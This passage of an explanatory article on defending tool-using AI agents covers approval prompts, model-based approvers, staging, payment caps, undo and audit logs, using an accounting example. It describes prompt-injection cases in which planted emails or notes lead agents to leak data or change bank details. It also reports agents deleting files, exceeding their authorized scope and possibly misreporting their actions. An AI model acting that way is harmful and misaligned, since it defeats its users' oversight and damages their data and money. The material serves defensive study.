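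A raw command can mislead programmers too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). One prompt asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. One remedy is to run the command on a copy of the files first and show the user what changed.

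To approve a change of bank details, the clerk needs to see the supplier's name, the old account, the new account and the source of the new number. The application should fill these in from the model's tool call and the company's records. If the model writes the description instead, a thief's email can influence the text meant to warn the clerk.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Two of Dongol's examples show how a correct decision can allow the wrong action. Alice's assistant reads an email and sends a reply after she approves it. The assistant's memory also holds private data. Sending this data is not part of the assistant's plan, but an attacker's email contains an instruction to send it.

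In the first example, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next call to the sending tool, whatever the call contains. Suppose she approves a reply, but the model follows the attacker's instructions before the plan sends it. The injected call then uses up her approval and sends the private data to the attacker. The monitor blocks Alice's reply because no approval is left.

In Call Approval, she approves the exact arguments:

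```
                 Alice approves              injected send(private data)
Tool Approval    the next send, any text     runs
Call Approval    send("Tuesday at 3")        blocked, unless the private

data is also "Tuesday at 3"
```

If the two texts match, the attacker receives only the message that Alice had already approved. Dongol proves that this version adds no leak for an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages. An attacker who can also time them learns whether the private data equals the reply, because a matching message goes out one step early. This leak could matter for a secret with few possible values, but Tool Approval can reveal the whole secret. Call Approval lets the assistant answer an email after reading it, whereas the fence permanently withdraws the sending tool.

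Tying an approval to a call's exact arguments isn't always enough, because an argument may refer to something that can change. Suppose a clerk approves `schedule_payment` for invoice 311, and the application looks up the supplier's account when the payment runs. If someone changes the account after the approval, the payment goes to the new account even though the call's arguments are the same. The approval should therefore cover the account and amount that the clerk saw, and lapse if either changes. For an attachment, the application can store a fingerprint of the file's contents when the clerk approves it, and check that the file still matches just before sending.

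### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden task

The third premise can fail even when the screen shows the exact call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices but lets it share "summary totals only" with the outside auditor. A vendor's note contains injected instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then requests permission to send the auditor that file.

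Hossain and colleagues use the term "cumulative violation" for a call that is forbidden only because of what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent may use a permitted tool to send a file with an unremarkable name to an auditor who is an approved recipient, but the call is forbidden because of how the agent made the file several steps before. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself.

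The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen, quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact call, which trusted software has recorded without relying on the agent's account. It then states the combined consequence, for example that the call would send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement and decides whether the transfer breaks the restriction.

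To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
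| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The ledger and the full log contain the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of how the facts are arranged. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the full log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger's arrangement may help, but 20 people per screen are too few to establish that. For violations that depended on several linked steps, each group approved 7 of 30.

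The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. This matters more at work than in the study, because most requests at work are legitimate. Suppose one request in a thousand is unsafe and reviewers make errors at the rates measured for the ledger. For every unsafe request, they would refuse about 140 legitimate ones, and they would still approve the unsafe one about a quarter of the time. Few offices would tolerate that many mistaken refusals for long, and reviewers would probably start refusing fewer requests.

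The software behind the ledger can also block calls itself. It tracks which files an agent derived from which sources, compares each proposed action with the user's restriction, and labels it "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it as a gate with two small open-weight models, blocking both violations and unknowns. The gate reduced the number of malicious runs in which the agent caused unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. With the gate, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

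The gate needs complete records. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of them, the gate blocked so many unknown cases that agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This seems a good use of that person's time, since code has already settled the cases it can.

### How often people say yes

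Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all the approval prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. Like the bank staff who nearly always follow a credit score, these users may be careless, or they may be seeing mostly safe requests, since most commands in a coding session are routine.

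A test with a known bad request can separate the two explanations. In a test for Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk responsible for her employer's money may well do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, though, since the stakes didn't change between the first prompt and the fiftieth. The figures also come from Anthropic, which published them to support replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer.

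Smaller studies had similar findings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 agent users, of whom only three said they read consent prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust in the agent, time, and fatigue. A manager who doubles the clerk's workload therefore weakens the approval step, even if the software stays the same.

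Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading plans more closely, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would spot an attack. A plan that the clerk approves before the assistant opens the mail also can't include the account number the mail contains.

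### Asking less often

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, an obvious response is to send them fewer. Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 commercial systems they examined, but in only five of 59 research papers. They compared what each system asks about, how much one decision covers, what triggers the question, which answers the user can give, what she sees, and how the designers try to reduce fatigue. The main ways to reduce it all have a drawback:

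| Method | What runs without a new question | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Later calls of the same kind | Permissions grow with each click |
| Permission for a session | Every covered call until the session ends | Includes calls made after the agent reads hostile text |
| Sandbox | Calls that stay inside an isolated environment | Depends on how well someone configured the sandbox |
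| Approval of a plan | The steps in the plan | Some details are unknown when the user decides |
| Risk threshold | Calls that the software rates as low-risk | The software has to rate the risk correctly |

Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to Anthropic figures that Wang and colleagues cite. RTBAS, a research prototype with a risk threshold, stopped every targeted attack in its tests while losing 2% of its usefulness, but none of the 21 commercial systems had adopted the method.

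Kolluri and colleagues use data labels to decide when to ask. Their agent, Prudentia, needs approval only for calls that fail a label check. They measure the demand on people in two ways:

```
human load  =  number of calls needing a person, over all completed tasks
TCR@k       =  share of all tasks completed with at most k such calls each
```

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without asking anyone. These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini, an older reasoning model:

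| Agent | Human load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted values | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals. The tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, and the agent could do both without reading untrusted text.

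Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means vouching for it so that its label changes from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the user endorses the email before the agent reads it, she makes one decision instead of approving ten calls. On tasks where the content determines the next step, choosing between endorsement and later approval cut the human load by a factor of up to 2.5.

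However, one endorsement can be harder to get right than ten approvals. If the clerk endorses the supplier's to-do list after skimming the first two items, the label no longer blocks the third, a change of bank account. Her endorsement also covers text she can't see, such as an instruction in white one-pixel type. Endorsement suits a list that a colleague wrote and the clerk has checked. For a supplier's email, the company should still require approval of the exact bank change.

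Kolluri and colleagues count each endorsement or approval as one intervention, no matter how long the user takes, and assume that the user decides correctly. Their results therefore show that an agent can interrupt people much less often, but not that people make good decisions when it does interrupt them.

They chose to ask about each disclosure of confidential data rather than offer a similar one-off decision, because whether the clerk may share a document depends on who will receive it and why.

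### Permissions that users set in advance

Users can also write rules beforehand. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, most of them research proposals from 2024 to 2026, that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Twelve keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven define the rules formally, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to a model, but no system does all three.

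Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious omission because users may not realise that a rule is too broad until the agent has used it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an experiment with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one.

The commercial agents did better at letting users revise permissions, with exceptions. After giving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, users couldn't revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT required.

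Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to ask the user for approval constantly or to let a model decide, which the user can barely inspect or control.

### Models as approvers

In coding tools, the second option is becoming more common. In April, OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional setting for its coding agent Codex. In August, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Using data from April, Wang and colleagues had written that no deployed system relied on a model alone to determine whether an action was safe. That is no longer true of Claude Code's default, although the tool goes back to asking the user after repeated refusals.

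A model that approves actions is a kind of policy gate in which the model interprets the rules, so the output it approves is still acting output.

Having a model approve actions instead of a person greatly reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

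Error rates vary enormously between tests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran an independent test of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on software operations tasks. Their figures look far worse than the developers' own:

| Approver | Unsafe or out-of-scope actions tested | Approved | Source |
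|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first version | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, first version | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, August | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic injections that steal data or run code | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
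| Claude Code | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | Yang and colleagues |

Much of the gap comes from differences in what the approvers had to recognise. The developers mostly tested actions that look dangerous, such as sending secrets to an outside address, while Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the benchmark permits it to delete only that user's files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any earlier tool result had stated. A human reviewer with the same information couldn't have known the rule either, but might have asked.

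Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the user had authorized. On the same recorded actions, the three approvers' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentence was complete and correct because the researchers took it from the benchmark's answers, which a busy user can't do.

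Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that the approver will apply it. Codex's approver rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the extra sentence, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk. In nearly all of these cases, its stated reasons included that the action was small, limited in scope or reversible.

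In most of the cases Anthropic examined where its approver let a dangerous action through, the approver had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. A payment of 4,200 euros to a known supplier doesn't look dangerous, so a model that checks for danger is unlikely to stop it. A coded rule can block the payment until a phone confirmation is recorded.

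Designers also have to choose what the approver may read. Claude Code's approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results, which could contain injected instructions, or the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. This can hide information the approver needs. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. When given the rules, the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations if they couldn't see tool results and 4% if they could. However, the tool results in that test contained no planted instructions. A safer compromise might be to have ordinary code look up the job's owner and pass only that field to the approver.

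Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This provides little evidence of how well the approver works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the models without it.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that adding a person as a second check after the model may stop few additional dangerous commands if that person sees the same stream of prompts. The model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943.

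A person can contribute more when she is asked few questions and has information the model lacks. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise warns that its approver is not a deterministic guarantee and evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. In the accounting department, a model could check outgoing receipts while the clerk approves changes of bank account, which may come up only a few times a week. The screen can show her both account numbers and the phone number already on file, and keep the approve button inactive until she has recorded her call to that number.

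## Staging, limits and undo

The clerk may phone the number on file, reach someone who lies to her, and approve a thief's account. The application can still limit the damage if it delays payments, caps how much can be paid out, or saves what it needs to reverse a change. These measures help whether an attacker, the model or the clerk caused the mistake.

### Holding an effect back

Staging means preparing an action without letting it take effect yet. Developers can do this in several ways:

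| Method | How it works | In the accounting example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The application saves an output that only the user can release | A reply waits in the drafts folder |
| Outbox | Outgoing actions wait in a queue for a check or a set time | A payment waits two days |
| Dry run | A service reports what a call would do without doing it | The payment system lists the accounts it would pay |
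| Isolated copy | Calls change a copy of the data | The assistant edits a copy of the supplier records |

A dry run changes nothing. The other methods need a commit step, in which the application puts the prepared changes into effect. Before that step, it can discard them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines an outbox with an isolated copy. While an agent works on a task, the system sends the agent's file changes to the copy and its messages to the outbox, and records which earlier results each one came from. It checks the whole task before committing any of it. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the path from the log to the message shows that the key may leak, and the check runs while the message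 is still in the outbox.

An ordinary agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit step, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around violations that span several steps and wrote the stand-ins themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller in other tests.

Payments are harder to stage than file edits. If the program crashes just after releasing a payment, it may restart with no record of whether the bank received the payment, and a second attempt could pay twice. Cordon gives each outgoing action a unique key and doesn't resend the action without evidence that the first attempt failed.

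### The worst loss with a cap and a delay

Suppose every earlier control has failed and the assistant is scheduling payments to a thief. It can make 20 payments a day of up to 10,000 euros each, and someone notices at the end of the third working day. The company could add a cap of 25,000 euros a day, a delay of two working days, or both:

```
worst loss = daily maximum × (days until someone notices − days of delay)

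no cap, no delay     200,000 × 3          =  600,000 euros
cap only              25,000 × 3          =   75,000 euros
delay only           200,000 × (3 − 2)    =  200,000 euros
cap and delay         25,000 × (3 − 2)    =   25,000 euros
```

A three-day delay would reduce the loss to zero, but only if someone notices the problem while the payments are still waiting. The clerk might get a list of pending payments every afternoon, for example. If the company finds out only from its bank statement, the delay postpones the discovery too and saves nothing. The cap works even if nobody is watching, but the loss can still grow by up to 25,000 euros a day.

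The cap has to apply to the total paid to all suppliers. With a separate cap for each of the clerk's 60 suppliers, the assistant could spread its payments and still send 200,000 euros a day. A cap on the assistant's payments also doesn't cover payments that the clerk enters by hand after the assistant has changed an account. The payment system should therefore limit all payments to recently changed accounts, whoever enters them.

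The company can also limit how many records the assistant may change, for example by letting it update bank details for at most five suppliers a day. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded all the deletions. The limit has to count affected records rather than requests, because a single request deleted PocketOS's database.

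A cap somewhat above the normal daily total will rarely delay legitimate work, and the application can send anything above it to the clerk. But a patient thief can stay below the cap. Caps also offer little protection against disclosure, because one leaked record may be all the attacker wants.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

After the commit step, the company's options depend on the kind of effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents can revise their work, distinguishes these:

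- **Reversible:** another action restores the earlier state exactly. If *a* is the action and *a*⁻¹ its reverse, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ changes nothing. An example is an edited supplier record whose old value the clerk can restore.
- **Compensable:** no action restores the earlier state exactly, but one can produce an acceptable state. If the company pays an invoice twice, the supplier can refund the second payment, although bank charges and two extra entries in the accounts remain.
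- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Once an outsider has read a confidential price list, the company can't make them forget it.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the other party. An honest supplier will refund a mistaken payment, for example, but a thief won't. *CoAgent* (2026), on several agents working at once, and *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, both treat payments as irreversible. That is the safer assumption for a payment to a new account.

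In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count even an edit to a record as reversible only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the person undoing the change already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. If the assistant enters a wrong account on Monday and the clerk restores the old one on Tuesday, this fully reverses the mistake only if no payment ran in between.

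Undoing a change can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit to another paragraph, and then restored the saved file. This erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A merge removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file alone for a person to sort out. For database records, they made the reversal conditional, which for the supplier record would look like this:

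```
set    account = old account
where  supplier = S  and  account = the one the assistant entered
```

If someone has since entered a third account, the condition fails and the third account stays.

The application has to prepare for undo before the action runs. *CoAgent* gives the example of a command that deletes a database along with the information needed to rebuild it. Each tool in that system therefore has a "prepare" part that saves the information needed to undo the action, a part that performs the action, and a part that reverses it.

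Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change or disclose something, they rated 115 as irreversible and 31 as fully restorable. They drafted these rough ratings with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 ratings, also with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and chose a more severe category for 67.

### GoEx and checking after the fact

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEx* for building model-driven actions around undo. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the code or call that produces it. In their "post-facto validation", the application runs the action, shows the user the result, and lets her keep or reverse it.

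GoEx, a system built by Patil and colleagues, offers two ways to reverse a database change. It can hold the database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which guarantees the reversal but slows the system and can make other users wait. Or a model can write a reverse command, which GoEx tries out with the original on a small test database. This method depends on the model, and Patil and colleagues describe it as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". One wrong reversal may be acceptable for a calendar entry, but it could ruin a company's accounts.

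For actions that GoEx can't reverse, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", limiting in advance how much harm an action can do. A user might accept the risk that an assistant sends a pizza to the wrong address but give it no access to her bank. GoEx confines damage mainly through coarse permissions. It chooses which credentials an action gets by searching the user's request for the name of a service. Developers can replace this very simple test.

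### Approving a command by its effects

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that also judges results, but does so before the application keeps them. The paper's example is the command `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project has its own file defining what "clean" does. An approver that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

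Their system, Caper, handles each shell command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off and records what the command does.
3. Ordinary code condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

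Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which ordinary programming requests can lead to harm. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each with a harmless version that uses the same request and command.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden effects | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
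| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which stages file changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-effect tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the command's effects without running it, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Running the command therefore helped mainly by reducing how much legitimate work the approver blocked. However, agents safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%).

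The tests included no attacker trying to fool Caper. A malicious program could detect the isolated environment and do nothing harmful there, or delay the damage until later. Restoring the snapshot can't undo anything sent outside the environment, so Caper switches off the network. An accounting application could use the same idea by running a payment against a copy of its records and a stand-in for the bank. The resulting report would show the receiving account and the amount, but not whether the account belongs to a thief.

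### When a correct decision goes out of date

Staging leaves more time for things to change between a decision and its effect. Suppose the clerk approves a payment for invoice 311 on Monday and the outbox holds it until Wednesday. On Tuesday, a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. The approval was correct when the clerk made it, but releasing the payment on Wednesday would pay the supplier twice.

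In September, Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposed tying each permission to the exact action and to the facts that justified it, then checking both again just before the action takes effect. Each permission works only once. Shu tested this on 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, simulating changes after the original decision. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid:

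| What the application checks | Invalid actions that ran |
|---|---|
| Only the original decision | 100% |
| Whether the action is still the same | 60.5% |
| Whether the circumstances still permit it | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

Each of the four versions let all 5,899 valid actions run. But the check can only catch changes in the facts it covers. On a broader benchmark by other researchers, 25% of 2,560 attacks got through because they depended on facts Shu's check left out, such as where data came from. The check also didn't prevent bad decisions. In AgentDojo, 1.6% of the original injection attacks succeeded both with and without it.

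An approval can become invalid even if the records stay the same. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested coding agents that were about to publish their work when the owner withdrew permission. A check for changes to the published resource alone let all 12 publications through, while a check that also covered the permission stopped them all. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 advisories, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, and in the other five, it remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

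Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose the clerk approves a payment to S's old account. S's account then changes, and she approves a payment to the new one but withdraws that approval. If the application asks separately whether a valid approval exists and whether the account is current, both answers are yes, although no valid approval covers the new account. The final check should therefore look for one approval that covers everything:

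```
release(payment), as one indivisible step:
    stop unless a valid, unused approval names this account and amount
    stop unless the account is still the supplier's current one
    stop unless the invoice is still unpaid
    stop unless paid_today + amount ≤ 25,000
    mark the approval as used and the invoice as paid
    add amount to paid_today
    queue the payment for the bank under its unique key
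```

The step has to be indivisible because otherwise two payments released at the same time could each pass the check against the cap and together exceed it.

### A lost television season

Also in October, the Swedish channel TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge* about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources blamed an AI agent. They said that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, which had taken hundreds of days of work.

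TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Its investigation then found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explains what the agent was doing on the server. The agent's role remains an allegation by unnamed sources, which TV4 denies.

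TV4's programme director acknowledged that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. A company that relies on backups should regularly practise restoring them and keep them where the agent's credentials don't give access, which PocketOS had not done.

### Does undo make prior checks unnecessary?

There is a good argument for relying on undo instead of checking every action beforehand when an agent edits drafts or files with a version history, because the application can reverse mistakes and people stop reading approval prompts. YoloFS, the staging file system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, lets an agent work freely on staged files until the user commits the changes. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often than the usual approval system, with the same 99% success rate. In 8 of 11 tasks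 with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it.

The argument fails for effects that leave the application. On SABER, where harm includes leaked credentials, Wu and colleagues found slightly more harm with YoloFS than with no approval. The difference is only about ten tasks, and YoloFS ran in different agent software, so it may not have caused the increase. But it clearly didn't reduce the harm, and Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once it has been sent. Patil and colleagues also accept that checking beforehand is sometimes better.

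Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report disasters than small mishaps, so these figures probably overstate how bad a typical mistake is.

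The company also has to know what to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that few systems could reverse the consequences of a bad memory, partly because they didn't record which actions had relied on it. Suppose the assistant falsely noted that someone had confirmed a supplier's account by phone, and the company discovers the error two months later. It would first have to find every payment that relied on the note, and by then the thief may have withdrawn the money.

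## Logs that explain an action

To find every payment that relied on the false note, the company needs a record that links each action to the data behind it. Many applications keep something much simpler, a log entry with the user, the operation and the time:

```
3 November 10:55   clerk 17   update_bank_details   supplier S
```

For fixed logic, this is usually enough. If the entry came from the supplier form, a developer can look up the values S submitted, read the matching rule in the program version that was running, and see why it accepted the new account.

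If the entry came from the assistant, much of the explanation is in the context that the application assembled for that single call and may not have kept. By the time someone asks about the entry, the clerk may have deleted the email, and the agent software may have replaced the conversation with a summary. The entry also names clerk 17, though she may have asked only for a summary of her mail.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) lists what else can change a run: the model and its settings, the prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and the environment. It also distinguishes the call an agent proposes from the call that runs, because a gate can make them differ. A log that holds only completed calls can therefore mislead. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent queries customer records and sends an email.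 The log omits that a policy check blocked the first email and that a person approved a modified one. From this log, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or got around the policy.

### A record of one bank change

Suppose supplier S complains in late November that it hasn't received its 4,200 euros. A sufficient record of the change of account might look like this:

```
request      388, from clerk 17: "deal with the new supplier mail"
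model        fixed version, medium effort; agent software 5.2
prompt       system message 31, tool descriptions 12
context      clerk's request                   trusted     hash 9c...
             mail 5512, from S's address       untrusted   hash 41...
             mail 5513, from supplier R        untrusted   hash d0...
raw output   full text in separate store                   hash 77...
parsed call  update_bank_details(S, account ending 8830)
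gate         policy 9: no phone confirmation, escalate     10:42
             confirmation and approval present, allow      10:55
approver     clerk 17, recorded a phone call               10:51
             approved                                      10:55
shown        old account ending 2291, new one ending 8830,
             source mail 5512, phone number ending 604
             (phone number last changed by action 6630)
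credential   task token: clerk 17, through the assistant,
             for S and the account ending 8830 only
effect       S's record, version 14 to 15: 2291 to 8830
             read back from the supplier records           10:55
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that an investigator can use to check that the stored copy matches what the model received. The last line comes from reading the supplier record after the tool runs, because a tool can report success without changing anything.

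The record shows who acted. The clerk requested and approved the change, and the assistant carried it out with a token that names both of them. The record also shows what happened, since the effect line gives both account numbers.

The change ran because the gate found a phone confirmation and an approval for this exact account. That explanation is complete because the gate is fixed logic. It's less certain why the model proposed the change. Mail 5512 is the most likely cause, since it's the only item that contains the new account number, but something in mail 5513 could have prompted the call.

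The record also shows that the real failure was action 6630, which had put a new phone number on file a month earlier at the thief's request. The clerk did phone the number on file, but she would look careless if the record left out what she saw.

Investigators can also trace events forwards through the log. If every payment entry includes the version of the supplier record it used, they can search for version 15 to find all the payments that went to the thief, including those the clerk entered by hand.

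Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, no matter how many events the log contains. If this log had no field for phone confirmations, for example, nobody could tell from it whether the assistant's earlier changes complied with the company's policy.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes a similar argument about legal questions. To establish that protected data left a company, a record has to show that the data belonged to a protected category and that the recipient was outside the company. An entry that reads "email sent" shows neither. To establish that a person could have intervened, the record has to show that she had the authority and the time to do so. The gate and approver lines above help because they show that the application held the call for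 13 minutes.

### Who writes the record

Ordinary code has to write these entries as the events happen. If the model wrote them through a logging tool, a thief's email could influence the log as easily as the payment. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the code around the model writes each record to a store that the agent can't modify. They don't measure how often models misreport, but the design doesn't depend on the rate. The recorder behind Hossain and colleagues' approval screen also doesn't use the agent's own account.

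The log also needs protection from people and programs that might edit it later. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash *h* also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))
```

If someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should sign the entries with a key kept elsewhere or regularly store the latest hash on another system. Nian and colleagues describe a gate that signs and chains its records. Together with the gate's safety checks, this adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model may take. Even so, *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that descriptions of the systems it surveyed did not show that their traces were protected against tampering.

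A hash chain doesn't show whether a log entry was true when it was written. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this weakness on recorded banking runs from AgentDojo. Their check flagged a transfer if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. When they planted one line of text that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, the check accepted 94% of the 403 runs it had flagged. They then changed the check to trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, and the planted line no longer worked in any run. The revised check works only if the attacker can't forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

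### Asking the model why it acted

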